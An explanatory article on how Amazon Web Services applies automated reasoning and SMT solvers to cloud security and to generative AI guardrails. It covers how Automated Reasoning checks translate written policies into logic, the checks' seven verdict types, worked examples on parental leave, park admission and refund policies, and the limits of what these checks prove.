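# Amazon's automated reasoning and formal methods for generative AI safety

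## Automated reasoning and how Amazon came to apply it to AI

Automated reasoning uses computer programs to prove or refute statements by mathematical logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has employed specialists in it since the mid-2010s, at first to check the security of its own cloud. Since December 2024, AWS has also offered the method to customers who run generative AI. One product compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Newer ones block forbidden actions by AI agents, which are language models that can call other software. Amazon's executives describe these products as a contribution to AI safety. How much they contribute depends on exactly what the logic proves, which is easiest to see in an example without AI.

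### What a solver does

Suppose a company has two rules on parental leave:

1. Anyone who works more than 20 hours a week counts as full-time.
2. Every full-time employee may take parental leave.

A manager claims that everyone who works at least 30 hours a week may take parental leave. Here $h$ is an employee's weekly hours, $F$ means "is full-time" and $L$ means "may take leave". The rules become $h > 20 \rightarrow F$ and $F \rightarrow L$, and the claim becomes $h \geq 30 \rightarrow L$.

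An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are built-in knowledge about things such as numbers and text strings. To check the manager's claim, we give the solver the two rules and the opposite of the claim, which is that an employee with $h \geq 30$ may not take leave. Since 30 hours is more than 20, the first rule makes this employee full-time, and the second rule then allows them to take leave. This is a contradiction, so no values of $h$, $F$ and $L$ satisfy all the constraints, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The claim is therefore true in every case where both rules are true. Logicians call this relation entailment and say that the rules entail the claim.

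If the claim is lowered to 15 hours, the solver does find values that fit, such as an employee who works 18 hours, is not full-time and has no right to leave. This is a counterexample, a case that obeys the rules and breaks the claim. The two rules are also consistent with an 18-hour employee who has a right to leave, so they entail neither that the company grants such employees leave nor that it refuses them.

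A counterexample resembles a failed test, but a tester has to choose the inputs, whereas the solver computed the 18 hours from the constraints. A counterexample must also fit the formal description, but it need not be possible in real life. For example, if the claim is that everyone with a right to leave works more than zero hours, a solver could return an employee who works minus five hours a week, because neither rule excludes negative hours. Such a result usually means that somebody forgot to write down a rule.

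The bigger difference is that passing a thousand tests covers only those thousand cases, while a proof covers every case. Amazon Science's primer, *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning*, illustrates this with a one-line program that checks whether $x + y$ equals $y + x$ for two ordinary computer integers. There are about 18 quintillion pairs to try. The primer reports that a test was abandoned after 48 hours and would have taken more than 1,360 years at 430 million pairs a second. A reasoning tool finishes in milliseconds by rewriting $x + y$ as $y + x$, which algebra permits for any numbers.

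Automated reasoning tools can't answer every question. Some questions take a solver too long, and a few, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, have no general method of solution. The tool then returns "don't know" or runs out of time. Amazon Science argues that, for most purposes, a tool that sometimes fails to answer is good enough provided that its definite answers are always right.

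### Why a proof is only as good as its premises

That proviso is close to what logicians mean by soundness. A proof method is logically sound when it never proves anything false from true premises, but soundness doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. If the company's handbook sets the full-time threshold at 35 hours and a clerk typed 20, the solver will still use correct steps to reach the false conclusion that a 30-hour employee may take leave.

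Contradictory premises cause a worse problem. If a third rule bars everyone from taking leave in their first year, a new employee on 40 hours may take leave under the second rule but not under the third, so the rules cannot all hold for this employee. Entailment depends only on cases in which all the rules hold. Because there are no such cases here, the rules entail every claim about the employee, including claims that contradict one another.

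Proofs about software also rest on premises, though less visible ones. In the addition example, a faulty compiler or processor could still make the program return the wrong answer. Amazon Science acknowledges that some assumption almost always remains, down to the physics of the chip. It concludes that testing will never disappear, because a test exercises the whole machine while a proof usually covers one layer of it. In an interview for AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Neha Rungta of AWS said, "You don't have the rules of the entire world," and added that knowing the rules for a complex system are right takes a great deal of work.

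### Cloud security before generative AI

Amazon's investment in automated reasoning goes back largely to one computer scientist, Byron Cook. Pavlus (2025) profiled him for Fast Company in *The Hallucination Slayer*, which Kognitos, a startup with a competing product, reprinted online as *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*. Automated reasoning was already well established in a few industries. Nearly all chip makers had adopted it after a flaw in Intel's Pentium processors cost the company half a billion dollars in 1994, and the French government had used it to verify the software of a driverless Paris Métro line. Cook had spent a decade working on the technique at Microsoft Research, and by 2014 he wanted to use his results outside the laboratory.

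At AWS he formed the Automated Reasoning Group and reported to Stephen Schmidt, then the chief information security officer. The group translated AWS's security protocols into mathematics and searched them for flaws. After engineers fixed the flaws, the group could use the same tools to prove that the system was secure as defined by the specification. Early on, the group found a vulnerability in the service that manages customers' encryption keys. James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, told Pavlus that some of the bugs had existed for years without the company's best experts or any attacker noticing them.

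Access policies became the group's best-known subject. AWS customers write these policies to control who may do what with their data. Each policy is a list of Allow and Deny statements about who sends a request, from which network, and for which file. A request goes through if at least one Allow statement matches it and no Deny statement does. When dozens of statements overlap, few people can see what the whole list permits. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues gave the policy language an exact logical meaning and presented Zelkova, a tool that turns policies into constraints for an SMT solver. To determine whether a stranger can read the data, the solver checks whether any request from outside satisfies the policy, which is the same form of question as the one about parental leave. An older AWS tool, described on the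 AWS security blog, lets customers test single requests, whereas Zelkova reasons about all possible requests.

Two services brought this to customers. IAM Access Analyzer determines who can reach a customer's resources (IAM is AWS's system for identities and permissions), and S3 Block Public Access checks whether a container of stored files is open to the internet. If the solver runs out of time, S3 Block Public Access cautiously treats the container as public and closes it to outsiders. This can lock out people who are entitled to the files, but it reduces the risk of exposing private files.

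The group and its colleagues also proved properties of low-level code. AWS's *What is Automated Reasoning?* gives the example of boot code, the first software a server runs, which AWS engineers prove secure for every boot configuration. This work has continued alongside the newer products. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus, a program that checks code against a mathematical specification of what the code should do. Amazon has used it on key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, the software that isolates different customers' virtual machines on the same hardware.

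All of this suited logic because an access policy or a computer program is already in a language with fixed rules of interpretation, so nobody has to guess what a sentence means before turning it into a formula. The properties worth proving are also short and fairly uncontroversial, such as that no outsider can read a given file. Even so, Cook has said that people inside Amazon found subtle contradictions when they tried to work out the exact details of AWS's own policy language. A staff handbook in English has neither advantage. In the press release for its first reasoning product for generative AI, AWS (2024) said that the method excels where a subject has "a well-defined set of rules", which is a real restriction on what one can ask a chatbot.

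### The move to AI products

According to Pavlus, customers in finance had grown used to "provable security" and wanted something like it for language models, which are prone to hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods. Cook and his collaborators built a prototype in the summer of 2023. On 3 December 2024, AWS announced a preview of Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a feature that compares a model's answer with rules written in logic, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024). General release followed on 6 August 2025, when AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* names Bedrock Guardrails among the products built on earlier work by Cook's team. AgentCore, a platform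 for running agents, reached general release in October 2025. In December 2025 AWS previewed policy controls for it, which S&P Global (2026) describes as automating rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that it checks each of an agent's calls to outside tools against approved policies and blocks violations. AWS had already used automated reasoning in IAM Access Analyzer years earlier, so Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, is mistaken in writing that no AWS service for customers had included it before a bug-hunting tool launched the previous day.

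### What Amazon's executives mean by safety

Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs AWS's work on agents, called ARc "a new milestone in AI safety" in a LinkedIn post that Pavlus quotes. Cook (2025), in a commentary for Fortune, recommended automated reasoning to companies that want to "safely scale AI and agent adoption while maintaining control and compliance". Both have a product to sell, and by safety they seem to mean what Cook calls "control and compliance".

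Cook was more specific with Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels (2026), in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*. Asked why trust matters so much for AI, he answered that the definition of good and bad behaviour is a specification, often about the order in which events happen. One example was a rule that calls to two procedures must strictly alternate. Another was a bank whose agents must never pass information between its consumer and investment wings. For high-stakes work, he would specify the limits within which agents may operate, enforce those limits, and then reason about the agents' combined behaviour so that "bad things don't happen and good things eventually do happen".

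That phrase is close to a textbook definition. Formal methods use logic to reason about computer systems. In this field, a safety property states that a particular bad event never occurs, and a liveness property states that some good event eventually does. The specification names the bad events, so an agent could satisfy every safety property on the list and still do harm that nobody had thought to list. Safety in this sense is narrower than what most people would understand by a safe AI. Cook acknowledges that the lists are hard to write. In the same conversation with Werner Vogels, he said the biggest challenges include autoformalization, in which a language model translates ordinary language into logic, and getting groups of people to agree on rules at all. He added that the underlying computations are hard enough that scale remains a problem.

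Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, based the commercial case on compounding errors in his December 2026 keynote. He said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves an agent with about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, assuming that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task, although an agent may well notice and repair some of its mistakes. Garman is right to worry about small error rates accumulating over long runs, but blocking forbidden actions would not necessarily restore the missing 63%. A checkpoint stops only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop an agent from booking the wrong flight within budget and with the right permissions. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) promises control of "rogue or unpredictable behavior" by proving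 that agents "keep within bounds", but logic can deliver only the part about bounds.

### Guardrails and alignment research

Products of this kind are guardrails, which check a model's inputs, outputs or actions without changing the model. Most guardrails involve no proofs. Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, offers several guardrails. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* lists filters for harmful content and the removal of personal data alongside ARc.

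Alignment research studies what a model is disposed to do and why, and tries to train it to have the intended aims. A guardrail acts only on the model's inputs and outputs, so a customer can put the same guardrail around another company's model. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) mentions OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini, whose internal workings an AWS customer cannot inspect.

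If a chatbot tends to tell employees who work 15 hours a week that they have a right to parental leave, a guardrail may catch that answer a thousand times, and the model will be just as likely to give it again. AWS's sample code for ARc sends the broken rule back to the model with a request to rewrite the answer. This may often help, but it changes the prompt, not the model. Pavlus mentions that Nova, Amazon's own family of models, uses automated reasoning to improve its "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. If that happens during training, automated reasoning helps to shape the model itself, which no guardrail does.

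## Turning a written policy into logical rules

ARc can check a chatbot's answer only against rules written in logic, so an English document such as a refund policy or staff handbook has to be translated first. In AWS's system, language models do most of the translation, and then a solver and human reviewers check it for mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describes the process.

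### The policy model

The translation produces a policy model, a set of typed variables and logical rules that represents the written policy. A person can read and edit it line by line. Despite its name, it is not an AI model, since it contains no neural network and generates no text. The solver uses only the policy model, so wherever the source document differs from it, the document has no effect on the proof. AWS calls the policy model an "Automated Reasoning policy", which makes it easy to confuse with the written policy.

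A policy model has three parts:

- **Datatypes** are lists of permitted values. A type for kinds of leave might contain parental, medical, bereavement and personal.
- **Variables** each have a name, a type and a description in English. The type can be true-or-false, a whole number, a decimal number or one of the datatypes.
- **Rules** are formulas about the variables in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. It puts the operator first, so "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)`.

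The solver doesn't use the English descriptions, but the language models that later translate a chatbot's answers depend on them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes them as the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't mention units, for example, a model may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24.

ARc uses only part of SMT-LIB. Rules can contain arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and "if-then", but no quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). Each rule therefore describes a single case, such as one employee or one ticket. A requirement that every team have somebody on site would need rewording, perhaps with a variable for the number of people present. An and colleagues argue that policies rarely need more than this because people write them for other people to read.

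### An example from a park

An and colleagues use a short policy on park admission as their running example. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a flat $10 processing fee. Visitors can also pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits, each worth $1 at the gate. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five, and using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% federal tax applies to the total expense.

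One of the resulting rules is:

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

In English, if the visit is in the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. Another is:

`(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)`

Twice the number of credits a customer uses must not exceed the fee after discounts. Each credit is worth one dollar, so credits can cover at most half of that fee.

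The second rule relies on an interpretation of the policy. Its variable `feeAfterDiscount` means the fee "after discounts are applied but before tax", but the policy has only the words "final admission", which could well include tax. For a senior who uses credits in the low season, the fee is $37.50 less 25%, plus the $10 processing fee, or about $38.13. Half of that is about $19, so the visitor can use 15 credits. If "final" included tax, half would be about $21 and the visitor could use 20. The lowest possible total would then fall from about $35.34 to $33.14, so a senior with $34 could enter only if "final" included tax. Both readings are logical, so a solver cannot determine which one the park intended.

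### How the Policy Model Creator works

AWS's Policy Model Creator (PMC) translates the policy into logic. It first splits the document into spans of text, because language models reason less reliably over long inputs with distracting material. A language model then reads each span, identifies the statements that logic can express, and writes datatypes, variables and rules for them. It refers to its earlier declarations for that span to avoid duplicates.

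Some of the output is malformed, for instance with a missing bracket. PMC sends the faulty lines back to the language model with the reason for the failure, and the model tries again. This loop fixes only malformed output. If the model had written 0.57 instead of 0.75 in the low-season rule, the formula would still pass.

PMC now has a small set of rules for each span and needs to join them. Two spans may use different names for one concept, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. To find such pairs, PMC computes an embedding for each variable, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

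$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. PMC groups similar variables, merges each group into one variable, and updates the rules to match. If two variables share a name but fall into different groups, it renames them. It then puts all the rules together and drops exact duplicates.

Similar meanings are not always identical, though. If PMC merged a fee before discount with a fee after discount, it would corrupt every rule that uses either. If it failed to merge two names for the same thing, rules using one name would not be connected to rules using the other. An and colleagues don't report how often PMC makes either mistake, but the second must be fairly common, because AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* lists overlapping variables as a frequent problem.

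At this stage, a language model has written the rules and variables have been merged based on their embeddings, but no solver has proved anything. In a test of scale, PMC turned a 274-page document into 600 datatypes, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. These counts show that the process can handle long documents, but not that the rules are right. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need about 24 hours to check them.

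### Looking for mistakes

AWS offers several ways to vet a policy model, and they catch different errors. The first is a linter, a program that searches for suspicious patterns such as variables that no rule uses, groups of rules that share no variables, and rules that contradict each other. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, which calls the linter's output a "quality report", gives an example of a contradiction in which one rule grants leave to all full-time employees and another refuses it to anyone with six months' service or less. A solver can detect that these rules conflict for new full-time employees, but the linter misses wrong rules that are consistent with each other.

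Inspecting the rules can catch those errors. PMC displays each rule in SMT-LIB for experts and in structured English for everyone else. It produces the English from fixed templates, so no language model can introduce a new error at this stage. A careful reader would notice 0.57 in place of 0.75, but boundary errors are harder to see. In the same troubleshooting guide, AWS repairs a policy whose source document requires "12+ months" of service, but the corrected rule contains `(> tenureMonths 12)`. An employee with exactly 12 months meets the written requirement but not the condition in the rule.

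Users can also write tests, each with a question, an answer and the expected result. These tests cover the whole system, including the translation of the answer, so a failure may come from the rules or from the translation. Since November 2025, ARc can also generate such tests, as AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). It draws the questions from the source document, so the generated tests save work but cannot reveal that the document is missing a rule.

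In another kind of test, the solver finds combinations of values that the rules permit, and the user judges whether they could really occur. This test involves no translation, so any fault must be in the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a full-time employee who is eligible for parental leave with three months' service, although the policy requires 12. English speakers usually take "employees with 12 months' service may take leave" to mean that only those employees may, but in logic that restriction needs a separate rule. These scenarios are probably the best way to find such gaps, because a reviewer who reads the rule tends to supply the missing "only" without noticing.

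The newest aid is the fidelity report, which compares the policy model with its source. AWS introduced the links from rules to source text in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (February 2026). The fidelity report breaks the document into single statements and lists the ones that support each rule and variable. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the policy model covers and how accurately the rules represent it. A passage that PMC skipped will have no rules beside it, and a rule that PMC invented should have no supporting statement. The scores are presumably a language model's estimates, not proofs, because judging whether a formula matches the intent of a sentence is itself a language task.

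An and colleagues tested human vetting on Ryanair's refund policy by running 62 test items against the raw policy model and a version that people had revised with these tools. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and ARc recognised 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11. The revision took several person-hours. Only about a third of the items were new to the revised model, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the tests.

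That risk grows when software makes the revisions. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a workflow, launched by AWS in June 2026, that proposes changes for the user to approve until a policy model passes its tests. AWS staff warn in *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* that this process can make a rule depart from the meaning of the source document, and their own demonstration may include an example. A policy model wrongly granted parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months' service. The software deleted the rule that granted leave after six months and added one that denies it to part-time staff. All four tests then passed. But unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the policy model can no longer prove that anyone is entitled to it.

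All of these methods can miss a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the park's staff never accept credits on public holidays, but the policy document doesn't say so. The policy model then has no variable for holidays, so the linter has nothing to flag and the solver's scenarios cannot include holidays. The fidelity report can still give a perfect score because the rules match the document. The rule will be added only if someone who knows the practice thinks of it.

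### Limits on documents, and rules that resist translation

AWS limits a source document to 5 MB and 50,000 characters, according to *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*. Customers can split a longer document and merge the parts, but AWS caps a policy definition at 500 rules, 200 variables and 50 datatypes, so the policy model from the 274-page test would not fit. ARc supports only US English, and exponents or irrational numbers may make the solver time out, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. An and colleagues write that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate without human help. For difficult prose, AWS recommends that customers first have a language model rewrite the document as if-then rules, but warns that the model may invent rules or drop exceptions.

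Vague words cause a different problem. AWS advises against subjective criteria and gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of unsuitable text. Suppose a handbook requires "reasonable notice" before leave. The company could replace the phrase with 14 days, which is clear but changes the policy. Or it could add a true-or-false variable, `isNoticeReasonable`, and make leave depend on it. The solver can apply that rule, but a language model would have to set the variable from the conversation. If the employee wrote "I gave reasonable notice", the model might set it to true, and the proof would then assume that the notice was reasonable, which is the point in dispute.

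Exceptions are easier to express, but PMC can miss them. Ryanair's policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. PMC translated both passages as unconditional rules, which contradict each other for exactly those passengers. People read the later passage as overriding the earlier one, but in ordinary logic all rules apply at once and none takes priority. One repair is to write the exception into the general rule:

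`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel) (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))) (not isRefundEligible))`

Every further exception needs another condition of this kind. Some formal languages avoid this. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for legislation in which exceptions override general rules. However, somebody has to write the law in Catala, whereas PMC starts from documents companies already have.

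A solver can prove that two clauses conflict, but it has no basis for choosing between them. AWS suggests resolving the clash over full-time employees with less than six months' service by merging the rules into one that grants leave to full-time employees with more than six months. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the rule that refused leave to newer employees, so the policy model no longer determines whether they may take it. Other passages are unclear. For example, Ryanair offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but only the airline can say whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify.

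### A use at Amazon Logistics

Engineering standards should be easier to translate, since they contain many numerical thresholds. AWS describes a case at Amazon Logistics, Amazon's delivery arm, which installs electric vehicle chargers at its delivery stations. An engineer used to spend about eight hours checking details such as cable sizes and load calculations in each proposal against regional regulations and internal specifications. In the new system, Anthropic's Claude divides the specifications into policy areas, and ARc turns them into policy models. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each proposal and extracts the values of the engineering variables, which ARc checks against the rules. AWS reports that the comparison now takes minutes and that engineers still make the decisions.

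Amazon was both seller and customer here, and the published case doesn't give the number of reviews, an error rate or a comparison with what engineers found by hand. The reported time saving is plausible, but the accuracy of the reviews is unknown. AWS also promises "no probabilistic uncertainty", which is true only of the solver's part of the work. If a proposal specifies a 10 mm² cable and Claude extracts the size as 16 mm², the solver may correctly prove that a 16 mm² cable meets the standard.

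## Checking an answer against the rules

Once a company has a policy model, ARc's Answer Verifier (AV) can compare a chatbot's answers with it. Language models first translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and an SMT solver then determines how the translation relates to the rules. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. AV therefore translates each text several times and compares the results before it returns a verdict.

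### Premises and conclusions

AV treats an answer as one or more if-then statements. The "if" part contains premises, $P$, which AV assumes to be true. The "then" part is a conclusion, $C$, stated in the answer. AWS's documentation calls $C$ the "claim".

An and colleagues give the example answer "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park." Its premise is `(>= totalAdmissionFund 50)` and its conclusion is `isEntryAllowed`. Premises usually come from the user's question, but this one comes from the answer. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, developers can mark which text comes from the user and which from the chatbot, but the models that translate the text determine which parts are premises and which are claims.

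A single answer can contain several such statements, and each gets its own verdict. HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, a repost of an article by an AWS product manager, gives the example of a chatbot that quotes the price of cloud storage in Virginia and in Sydney. AV checks the two prices separately, with the region as the premise and the price as the conclusion, so a mistake about Sydney doesn't affect the verdict on Virginia.

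The translating models can use only the variables in the policy model. If part of the text has no matching variable, they leave it out of the logic. AV can list such passages as "untranslated premises" or "untranslated claims", but the solver's check does not include them.

### Comparing several translations

By default, three language models translate the same text independently. AV then uses the solver to compare what their formulas mean, because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. For example, one model might write "more than 20 hours" as `(> hours 20)` and another as `(not (<= hours 20))`. LINC, an earlier research system, also produced several translations, but it took a majority vote on the final verdicts. AV's comparison is stricter, since translations with different meanings can still lead to the same verdict.

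Each pair of premises and conclusion gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. If $k$ is the number of translations, the score is

$$\text{confidence}(P, C) = \frac{\left|\{\,T : T \models (P \rightarrow C) \ \text{and}\ T \not\models \neg P\,\}\right|}{k}$$

where $T$ stands for one model's whole translation, $\models$ means "entails" and $\neg$ means "not". In words, the score is the share of translations that entail "if $P$, then $C$" without contradicting $P$.

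Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. If all three models translate this the same way, the score is 3/3. If one translates the answer as "not eligible", AV returns two competing pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

The condition about not contradicting $P$ deals with garbled translations. A model might write that such an employee is both eligible and ineligible. This translation implies that no such employee exists, so it entails every conclusion about one, just as contradictory rules do. Without the condition, it would count as support for whatever the other models wrote.

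One statement can also support another without the reverse being true. If the third model omits the words "full-time", it produces the broader statement that anyone with 18 months' service is eligible. This entails the narrower statement about full-time employees, so the narrower statement still scores 3/3. The broader statement scores only 1/3 because the narrower one does not entail it.

The default threshold is 3/3, so a pair needs the support of all three models, which can still agree on a wrong reading. If a pair falls below the threshold, AV adds a TranslationAmbiguous verdict. Customers can lower the threshold, and AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig* permits values down to 0. With three models, the score can only be a multiple of one third, so AWS's example of a high threshold, 0.9, has the same effect as 1.0, and its low example, 0.5, requires two of the three models.

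The language models that translate an answer into logic can also disagree in one run and agree in the next. In *The cure?* (2025), tecRacer, a consultancy that specialises in AWS, tried ARc on an invented company that insures against mythical creatures and caps cover at 50 zombies per incident. When the chatbot answered that basic insurance did not cover 51 zombies, ARc returned Valid in one run and TranslationAmbiguous in another. The article describes the data as the same, although the printed questions differ in one word ("hold" and "held"). This is a single informal test, but it fits ARc's design, because the randomness comes from the language models. The solver will give the same result if it receives the same formulas and has enough time.

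### The seven verdicts

Every finding has exactly one of seven types, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*. An and colleagues define the types by the conditions below, where $M$ is the policy model and $\wedge$ means "and". AV checks the conditions from top to bottom.

| Verdict | Condition | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long to process | Nothing about the answer |
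| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Only that the models read the text differently |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy model's variables | Nothing, since the solver checked nothing |
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules |
| Invalid | $M \wedge P \models \neg C$ | If the premises are true, the rules contradict the answer |
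| Valid | $M \wedge P \models C$ | If the premises are true, the answer follows from the rules |
| Satisfiable | $M \wedge P$ entails neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ | The answer depends on something that the premises leave open |

The last two columns assume that the rules represent the policy correctly and that the translation is right. If both are true, the solver can distinguish the bottom four rows with at most three checks. It checks whether $M$ and $P$ can be true together, whether both can be true with $C$, and whether both can be true with $\neg C$.

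The order matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. If AV tested for Valid first, an employee who claimed to be both full-time and part-time could get a Valid verdict for any answer. AV avoids this by testing for Impossible before it checks the conclusion.

An Impossible verdict does not indicate whether the answer is right. An and colleagues tested a question from a passenger whom Ryanair had refused to board, paired with the correct answer that the passenger could get a refund. ARc returned Impossible because PMC had written two conflicting refund rules. AWS advises developers to check the user's text for a contradiction first, then the policy model.

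Satisfiable is probably the easiest verdict to misread, because it sounds like mild approval. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates it with an incomplete answer. The policy requires a year's service and form HR-101, but the chatbot tells someone with two years' service that they qualify, without mentioning the form. A wrong answer can also be Satisfiable if the rules are too weak to refute it.

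In one of AWS's own examples, the policy grants parental leave to employees with at least a year's service, and the chatbot tells someone with three months' service that they qualify. AWS gives the verdict as Invalid, which is correct only if the policy model also has a rule that employees with less than a year's service don't qualify. Otherwise, the correct verdict is Satisfiable.

tecRacer may have run into a similar gap. The invented insurer bars vampires and zombies from sharing a coverage area and covers at most four vampires per household. A chatbot nevertheless confirmed that a basic policy covered five vampires and ten zombies living together, and ARc returned Satisfiable. The translated rule about vampires and zombies concludes that "cohabitation" is not allowed, but it doesn't mention cover. If no other rule connects the two, the solver cannot get from forbidden cohabitation to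 refused insurance. tecRacer presents the result as progress, since an earlier wording of the question had produced Impossible, but on a plain reading of the insurer's rules the answer was wrong.

AV also returns evidence with its verdicts. A Valid verdict comes with the rules that support the conclusion, and an Invalid one with the rules that contradict it. An and colleagues write that these rules are enough to repeat the proof with a separate program. A Satisfiable verdict comes with two scenarios, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. For an ambiguous translation, AV returns two competing readings and a case that fits one but not the other. AV also warns if a premise or conclusion, such as "you either work full-time or you don't", is true or false regardless of the policy.

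### Can a senior visit the park for $35.40?

In An and colleagues' park policy example, a senior with a budget of $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. All three models translate the exchange into the same premises, `(= ageClass SENIOR)`, `isLowSeason` and `(= totalAdmissionFund 35.4)`, and the same conclusion, `(not isEntryAllowed)`.

Besides using the senior discount, visitors may buy credits at $0.60 each and use them as dollars at the gate. Without the credits, the chatbot's answer looks right, because the full discount brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

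| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee (75% of $50) | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount (40%, or 25% with credits) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| Fee with the $10 processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee covered by credits | $0 | $15.00 |
| Remainder in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Total expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
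| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With 15 credits, the senior can get in and has about six cents left. Using credits lowers the discount, which adds $5.625 to the fee, but 15 credits at 40 cents each save $6. No other number of credits works. Ten would bring the total to about $37.54, which is more than the senior has, and 20 would exceed the limit of half the fee.

The solver found a counterexample to the chatbot's "no", in which the visitor buys three packs of five credits and gets in. It also found a scenario consistent with the "no", in which the visitor buys no credits and stays outside. The premises don't determine whether the visitor buys credits, so the verdict is Satisfiable and the chatbot's answer does not follow from the rules.

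An and colleagues also gave the policy, the question and the answer to two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both calculated $35.75 and approved the answer. They considered credits but rejected them because the discount was lower, without working out the total. Today's stronger models may well get this sum right, and one example is weak evidence of how often either method fails. It does show the advantage of a solver, which must account for every permitted number of credits before it can return Valid.

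Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, since the senior can visit the park. ARc returns Satisfiable rather than Invalid because its rules describe one visit at a time, and in some visits the senior buys no credits. "$35.40 is not enough" means that no way of paying will work. The translation would need a quantifier to express this directly, and ARc's logic has none. For the same reason, a plain "yes" would also be Satisfiable. "Yes, if you buy 15 credits" should be Valid, because it states the missing choice as a premise.

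### Where a Valid verdict can mislead

AWS publishes a list of ARc's limitations, several of which mean that an answer can be rated Valid and still be wrong or improper.

In one AWS example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. Suppose the policy model has a rule that students with a doctor's note may submit late, and a variable `hasDoctorsNote`, but no variable for whether the note is genuine. The models can then record only that the student has a note. The right to submit late follows from the rule, so the verdict is Valid. The proof is correct, but it omits the most important fact, that the note is fake.

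AWS's pages differ slightly on whether the user would get a warning. The concepts page says ARc should list the fake note as an untranslated premise, while the page on test results says only that this happens in "some cases". An application that looks only at the verdict will miss any such warning. The company could add a variable for whether a note is genuine, but it would have to foresee the problem.

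A false premise from the user causes a similar problem. If an employee with six months' service tells the chatbot they have worked there for two years, the models will translate this as `tenureMonths = 24`, and ARc may correctly prove that someone with 24 months' service can take leave. AWS describes a valid answer as correct "given the premises and your policy rules". ARc does not look up employment records. The developer would have to build an application that does so and includes the real start date in the text it submits.

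The chatbot can also introduce false premises. AWS's example of a Valid answer is "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months." If the employee never mentioned their length of service and the chatbot made up the figure, the models could still treat it as a premise, and the verdict would still be Valid. This would be a hallucination, the kind of error AWS sells ARc to catch. The check works best when the chatbot gets the facts right but misapplies the rules.

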